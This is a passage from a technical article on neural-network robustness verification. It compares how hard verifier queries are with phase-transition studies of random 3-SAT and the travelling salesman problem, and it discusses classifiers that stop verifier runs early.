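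In simulations on the recorded runs, early stopping cut the total running time by 64 per cent on average, with almost as many queries solved. The classifiers identified 84 per cent of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5 per cent of the solvable queries that ran beyond the first ten seconds. The reduction is large because timeouts take up most of the running time. On a benchmark of 500 queries about a vision transformer, α,β-CROWN used 41.5 of its 41.9 GPU hours on the 249 queries that timed out, and about five seconds on each of the 251 it solved. Early stopping reduced the total to 1.9 hours, with all 251 still solved.

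Several of the features that the classifiers use measure closeness to the boundary:

| Feature | What it says about the smallest margin in the region |
|---|---|
| Prediction margin | the margin at the original input, so an upper limit that ignores the radius |
| Attack margin | the margin at the best input the attack found, a tighter upper limit |
| Initial and improved bounds | lower limits from the relaxation before any splitting |
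| Current bounds | limits updated as the search proceeds |

For α,β-CROWN, the most important features were the number of subproblems, the number already examined and the current lower bound. The attack margin and the initial bounds mattered mainly at the early checkpoints and were decisive only on two fully connected digit networks, where α,β-CROWN spends up to 240 seconds refining its bounds with an integer program. The prediction margin mattered little except for VeriNet, an exception Kaulen and colleagues attribute to that solver's weak attack. The number of unstable neurons also had little influence, perhaps because solvers could explore only a small part of the tree in 600 seconds.

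One of their benchmarks holds closeness nearly constant. For each image, bisection finds the smallest radius, up to 0.005, at which an attack produces a counterexample, and the query is set at 0.7 times that radius. In the invented network, a proof at 0.7 ε* needs only 27 cases. On this benchmark, whose network is a much larger image classifier, α,β-CROWN solved 198 of the 500 queries and VeriNet 133. The attack may have overestimated ε* for some images, putting those queries closer to the boundary than 0.7. But all the queries have the same nominal distance from the boundary, so that distance alone cannot explain why some finished and most did not. The timeout classifier for α,β-CROWN, which used the bounds and the growth of the search tree, identified practically every timeout and misjudged about 2 per cent of the solvable queries.

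## Random satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem

Bosman and colleagues attributed many of their failed searches to queries "around the transition phase". The phrase resembles the physics term "phase transition", which means an abrupt change such as ice melting at a fixed temperature. In the early 1990s, computer scientists began to use the physics term for search problems whose answer switches abruptly between "yes" and "no" as one number changes. They found that the slowest problems cluster around the switch. One of their studies alone used several million problems, so the pattern is much better documented for these search problems than for robustness queries.

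### Where the hard problems lie

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample within a given radius is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method is fast on every instance. In practice, though, typical instances of many NP-complete problems are easy. In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor conjectured that every NP-complete problem has at least one "order parameter", such as a measure of how tightly an instance is constrained, and that the hard instances lie near a critical value of it.

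Their first example is the Hamilton circuit, a closed route along the links of a graph that visits every point exactly once. They generated random graphs with different average numbers of links per point. According to theory, circuits go from very rare to very common at about $\ln N + \ln\ln N$ links per point in a graph with $N$ points (about 6 for 100 points), and the experiments agreed. A backtracking search also took longest at about this number of links. With few links, it soon runs into dead ends, and with many, it soon completes a circuit. In between, the graph contains many routes that visit almost every point and then fail, which the search discovers only near the end of each route. Inputs with a small positive margin, where gradient attacks get stuck, are similar near misses in a robustness query.

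The peak also appeared for graphs that Cheeseman and colleagues had built to contain a circuit, so finding a solution can be hard even when one is guaranteed to exist. But they used only 20 graphs per setting for this problem. For colouring the points of a graph so that linked points have different colours, they used about five per setting, and none inside the transition because the runs took too long.

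Cheeseman and colleagues also considered whether the peak in difficulty came from their choice of search method. Two quite different methods had trouble with graph colouring in the same range, and they took this as confirmation that the difficulty is intrinsic to the problem. Bunel and colleagues reasoned the same way about their verifiers.

### Random 3-SAT

The best-studied case is satisfiability, the question of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses, all of which must be true, and each clause has three entries, such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$". To generate a random formula, an experimenter picks three different variables for each clause and negates each variable with probability one half. The order parameter is the number of clauses divided by the number of variables.

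A clause fails for only one of the eight settings of its three variables, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. A formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses therefore has

$$2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^m$$

solutions on average. For large $n$, this number is close to zero if the ratio $m/n$ is above $\ln 2 / \ln(8/7) \approx 5.19$, and almost every formula is then unsatisfiable. The change actually happens at a lower ratio. At 200 variables and 854 clauses (a ratio of 4.27), the average is about 48 billion solutions, yet about half of all formulas have none.

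The usual complete method, DPLL, works much like branch and bound on neuron states. It sets a variable to true or false and simplifies the formula. If a clause has only one entry left, that entry must be true, which may force the values of other variables. If a clause has none left, the branch has failed, and the solver goes back and tries the other value. The solver returns "satisfiable" as soon as it finds a solution and "unsatisfiable" only after every branch has failed.

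Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) noted in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* that random formulas often seem surprisingly easy, and showed how to choose the distribution so that they are hard. Cook and Mitchell (1997) report in *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem* that the DPLL algorithm settles most formulas very quickly when they have fewer than about three clauses per variable. Formulas with more than six are moderately harder, and those in between are dramatically harder, with the peak near the ratio where half are satisfiable. Another group found the same pattern with a substantially different algorithm, and Cook and Mitchell conjecture that the pattern holds for all reasonable complete methods.

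Crawford and Auton (1996) measured the peak with a fast DPLL-family solver in *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*. Each entry in the table is the average number of branch points, where the solver had to try both values of a variable, over 1,000 formulas.

| Variables | Ratio with about half satisfiable | Branch points at that ratio | Branch points at a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
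| 100 | 4.30 | 36 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 4.27 | 1,268 | 8.3 |
| 300 | 4.26 | 44,646 | 24 |

Solving a 300-variable formula took an average of 141 seconds at the peak and 0.39 seconds at a ratio of 10. The number of branch points doubles with every 19.5 extra variables at the peak and with every 68.2 at a ratio of 10. If the trend continued to 1,000 variables, a formula at the peak would need about $3 \times 10^{15}$ branch points, while Crawford and Auton measured about 26,000 at a ratio of 10.

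They also looked at 100,000 formulas with 200 variables close to the peak. The quickest formula to solve was satisfiable and needed 9 branch points, presumably because the solver went almost straight to a solution. The quickest unsatisfiable formula needed 305. Violated and verified robustness queries differ in the same way.

Gent and Walsh (1994) found rare formulas with few clauses, far from the peak, that were much harder than any near it. Crawford and Auton looked for such formulas among a million at each ratio from 1.8 to 3.0, and the hardest one was still many times easier than the easiest unsatisfiable formula near the peak. They suspect that Gent and Walsh's solver caused the earlier result, because it picked variables in an essentially random order fixed in advance and so sometimes made bad choices early on.

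The height of the peak also depends on how the formulas are generated. Cook and Mitchell describe formulas whose clauses vary in length, excluding trivial and very short clauses. These formulas show the same easy-hard-easy pattern, but the peak is much lower.

### What theorems establish

Mathematicians have proved only part of this picture. In 1999, Ehud Friedgut showed that the change from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable happens within a band of ratios that narrows as the number of variables grows. His theorem leaves open whether the band settles at a fixed ratio. In 2015, Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun proved that it does, at the value physicists had predicted, for sufficiently long clauses, but their proof does not cover clauses of length three. The value of about 4.27 for 3-SAT therefore rests on experiments and physicists' non-rigorous calculations. Crawford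 and Auton's best fit to formulas with up to 300 variables gives a limit near 4.258.

These theorems concern whether a formula is satisfiable, not how long a solver needs to decide it. A threshold can exist without a peak in solving time. Random 2-SAT formulas, which have two entries per clause, provably switch from satisfiable to unsatisfiable at one clause per variable, yet a solver can decide any 2-SAT formula in linear time. Likewise, the invented network keeps its critical radius under the joint relaxation but loses its peak in solving time.

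In 1988, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that at any fixed ratio far enough above the threshold, almost every random 3-SAT formula needs a resolution proof of unsatisfiability whose length grows exponentially with the number of variables. Resolution combines two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, into a new clause without that variable. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when repeated steps can produce an empty clause. As *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* explains, a DPLL-type solver produces a resolution proof whenever it runs on an unsatisfiable formula, so the length of the shortest proof is a lower limit on its running time.

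Formulas at a ratio of 10 are therefore easy only compared with those at the peak, and Crawford and Auton's doubling with every 68.2 variables shows this exponential growth in practice. Robustness queries are easier at small radii. As the radius shrinks, the relaxation error goes to zero and the margin approaches its value at the original input, so a single bound proves robustness at every small enough radius. On a large trained network, however, that radius can be too small to be useful.

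No theorem settles whether solving time must peak at the threshold for all solvers. The clause-to-variable ratio at which solving time starts to grow exponentially with the number of variables also appears to differ between solvers, whereas the ratio at which half the formulas are satisfiable does not depend on the solver.

### A tour within a length limit

The travelling salesman problem is a closer match to a robustness query. Its decision version is to determine whether a tour of length at most $l$ can visit every city on a list and return to the start. Gent and Walsh (1996), in *The TSP phase transition*, placed $n$ cities at random in a square of area $A$ and used $l/\sqrt{nA}$ as the order parameter. Their solver builds tours piece by piece and abandons a partial tour when its length plus a lower bound on the length of the rest is too large.

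A solver ran on 1,000 random travelling salesman problems at each limit on tour length. With 18, 24 and 30 cities, the median number of partial tours it examined peaked at the limit where about half of the problems have a short enough tour. For 24 cities in a square with sides of 1,000, this limit is about 4,170, and the shortest tour averages 4,158. Problems with 6 or 12 cities were too small to show a clear peak.

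With 24 cities, the slowest of the 1,000 problems could take orders of magnitude longer than the median, sometimes even at generous limits where most problems were trivial. Gent and Walsh attribute these slow cases to poor choices early in the search, much as Crawford and Auton did for satisfiability.

To check that the pattern does not depend on random positions, they also drew 1,000 sets of 24 cities from the 48 state capitals of the mainland United States. The peak appeared again, at a smaller value of the order parameter, and solving typically took more effort. *On the Phase Transition of the Euclidean Travelling Salesman Problem* reports a similar result for a version in which the salesman must reach each city within a set time. Its hardest random instances also lie in the region where instances change from almost always solvable to almost never solvable.

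Gent and Walsh also tried simulated annealing, a randomised search that can find a tour within the length limit but cannot prove that none exists. The search effort grew rapidly as the limit approached the boundary from the side where such tours exist. Gradient attacks on the invented network show the same pattern.

### Matching tour length to radius

A robustness query asks whether a network misclassifies any input within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, just as the travelling salesman decision problem asks whether any tour has at most a given length. The answer to the query changes at $\varepsilon^*$, the distance to the nearest misclassified input, and the salesman's answer changes at the shortest tour length, $l_{\text{opt}}$. Tjeng and colleagues' search for the nearest counterexample therefore corresponds to finding the shortest tour.

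Gent and Walsh use this relation to explain why finding the shortest tour is hard. When lengths are whole numbers, a solver has to show that a tour of length $l_{\text{opt}}$ exists and that none of length $l_{\text{opt}} - 1$ does. They argue that both decisions probably lie close to the peak, especially when there are many cities. They infer this from the results for random problems, and did not solve one fixed set of cities at a series of limits, which would be the equivalent of a radius sweep for one image. The blocks-world work by Slaney and Thiébaux comes nearer to this, because it relates the effort of a decision to the distance from that problem's own optimum.

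The way branch and bound works partly explains the shape of the curve for a single instance. Suppose the solver always splits in the same order and abandons a partial tour when its lower bound exceeds $l$. If $l$ is raised, the solver keeps every partial tour it kept before, and possibly more. Below $l_{\text{opt}}$ it has to examine all of them, so its effort never falls as $l$ rises towards $l_{\text{opt}}$. The same argument applies to a verifier with a fixed splitting order and triangles computed for the region. Enlarging the region cannot improve any bound on the margin, so the proof at a smaller radius is never longer than the proof at a larger one. Verifiers that choose their splits by score can break this rule, because the scores also change with the radius.

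Above the optimum the argument gives no such guarantee. The solver can prune fewer partial tours at higher limits, and it gains only because it may stop at the first tour within the limit. A solver that rarely finds one, such as SYMPHONY without an attack, may take just as long or longer. The fall in difficulty above the optimum therefore depends on how good the solver is at finding solutions, whereas the rise below it comes from the structure of the search.

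The parallel between the radius and the salesman's limit on tour length is imperfect. Changing the limit moves only the threshold and leaves the lower bounds on tour lengths the same, while increasing the radius also loosens the relaxation. Experiments that keep the region fixed and change the margin threshold, such as Katz and colleagues' second test of the aircraft networks, are a closer parallel.

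### One instance or a population

The satisfiability experiments use different random formulas for each ratio, whereas a radius sweep keeps the same network and image throughout, and the answer changes exactly once. Adding random clauses one at a time to a single formula is closer to a radius sweep, because once the formula is unsatisfiable, further clauses can't make it satisfiable again. Each sequence of clauses therefore has its own critical number of clauses, and the share of satisfiable formulas with $m$ clauses is the share of sequences whose critical number is above $m$. In the same way, the share of images on which a network is robust at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share whose critical radius is above $\varepsilon$.

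The important difference is how much the critical values vary within the population. The table gives their standard deviation as a percentage of their typical value. The satisfiability figures are estimates from the slope of Crawford and Auton's data near the halfway point, assuming the critical numbers follow a bell curve. The salesman figures come from Gent and Walsh's table of shortest tours, and the last row from Bosman and colleagues' nine-layer digit network.

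| Population | Size | Spread of the critical value |
|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT | 20 variables | 16% |
| | 100 variables | 5% |
| | 200 variables | 3% |
| Travelling salesman, random cities | 6 cities | 17% |
| | 12 cities | 11% |
| | 30 cities | 6% |
| Digit images on one network | 9 layers | 53% |

Random formulas of the same size have almost the same critical ratio, so setting the ratio to 4.27 puts nearly every formula close to its own peak difficulty. No single radius is close to the peak for nearly every image, so averaging over images blurs the peak.

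The spread in the first two populations shrinks as the problems grow. A plausible reason is that a large random formula combines hundreds of independent clauses, so the differences between clauses largely cancel out. Enlarging a network does not average out the differences between images in this way, because a digit that looks like a badly written 7 can stay close to the class of 7s however many neurons the network has. No one appears to have proved a limit theorem for the critical radii of trained networks, or to have shown that their spread narrows as networks grow. Researchers could test for narrowing by training networks of increasing size in the same way and measuring the spread of critical radii for each, using searches like those of Bosman and colleagues.

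### The comparison item by item

The three problems correspond as follows.

| | Random 3-SAT | Travelling salesman | Robustness query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity varied | clauses per variable | length limit $l$ | radius $\varepsilon$ |
| "Yes" means | a satisfying assignment exists | a tour within the limit exists | a counterexample exists |
| "Yes" becomes more likely when | the ratio falls | the limit rises | the radius rises |
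| Answer changes at | about 4.27 for large formulas | each problem's own $l_{\text{opt}}$ | each image's own $\varepsilon^*$ |
| Evidence for "yes" | one assignment | one tour | one input |
| Evidence for "no" | every branch fails | every partial tour is too long | every case has a positive margin |

Enlarging the ball has the same effect as removing clauses, since both add solutions without removing any. This correspondence is exact, as are the single change of answer, the imbalance between evidence for "yes" and evidence for "no", and the link between a query and the search for the nearest counterexample. For any branch-and-bound solver with a fixed splitting order, effort rises towards the critical value from the "no" side.

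The other parts of the analogy are only suggestive. Experiments on random formulas cannot show that trained networks have a peak of the same height or width, because even among random formulas the height depends on how the experimenter generates the clauses. Training also changes how hard robustness queries are, as it did for the DiffAI network. Gent and Walsh's results for state capitals are some evidence that such a peak can occur outside random data, although at a different position.

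The crossover ratio of 4.27 also cannot be used to predict which queries will be slow. Crawford and Auton warn that this ratio is specific to random 3-SAT and probably has little or no relation to the ratio at which formulas from other sources change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable. Their warning applies to the formulas that Jia and Rinard's verifier builds for binarized networks, because most of the clauses in such a formula describe the network itself, and counting them does not show how close the query's radius is to $\varepsilon^*$.
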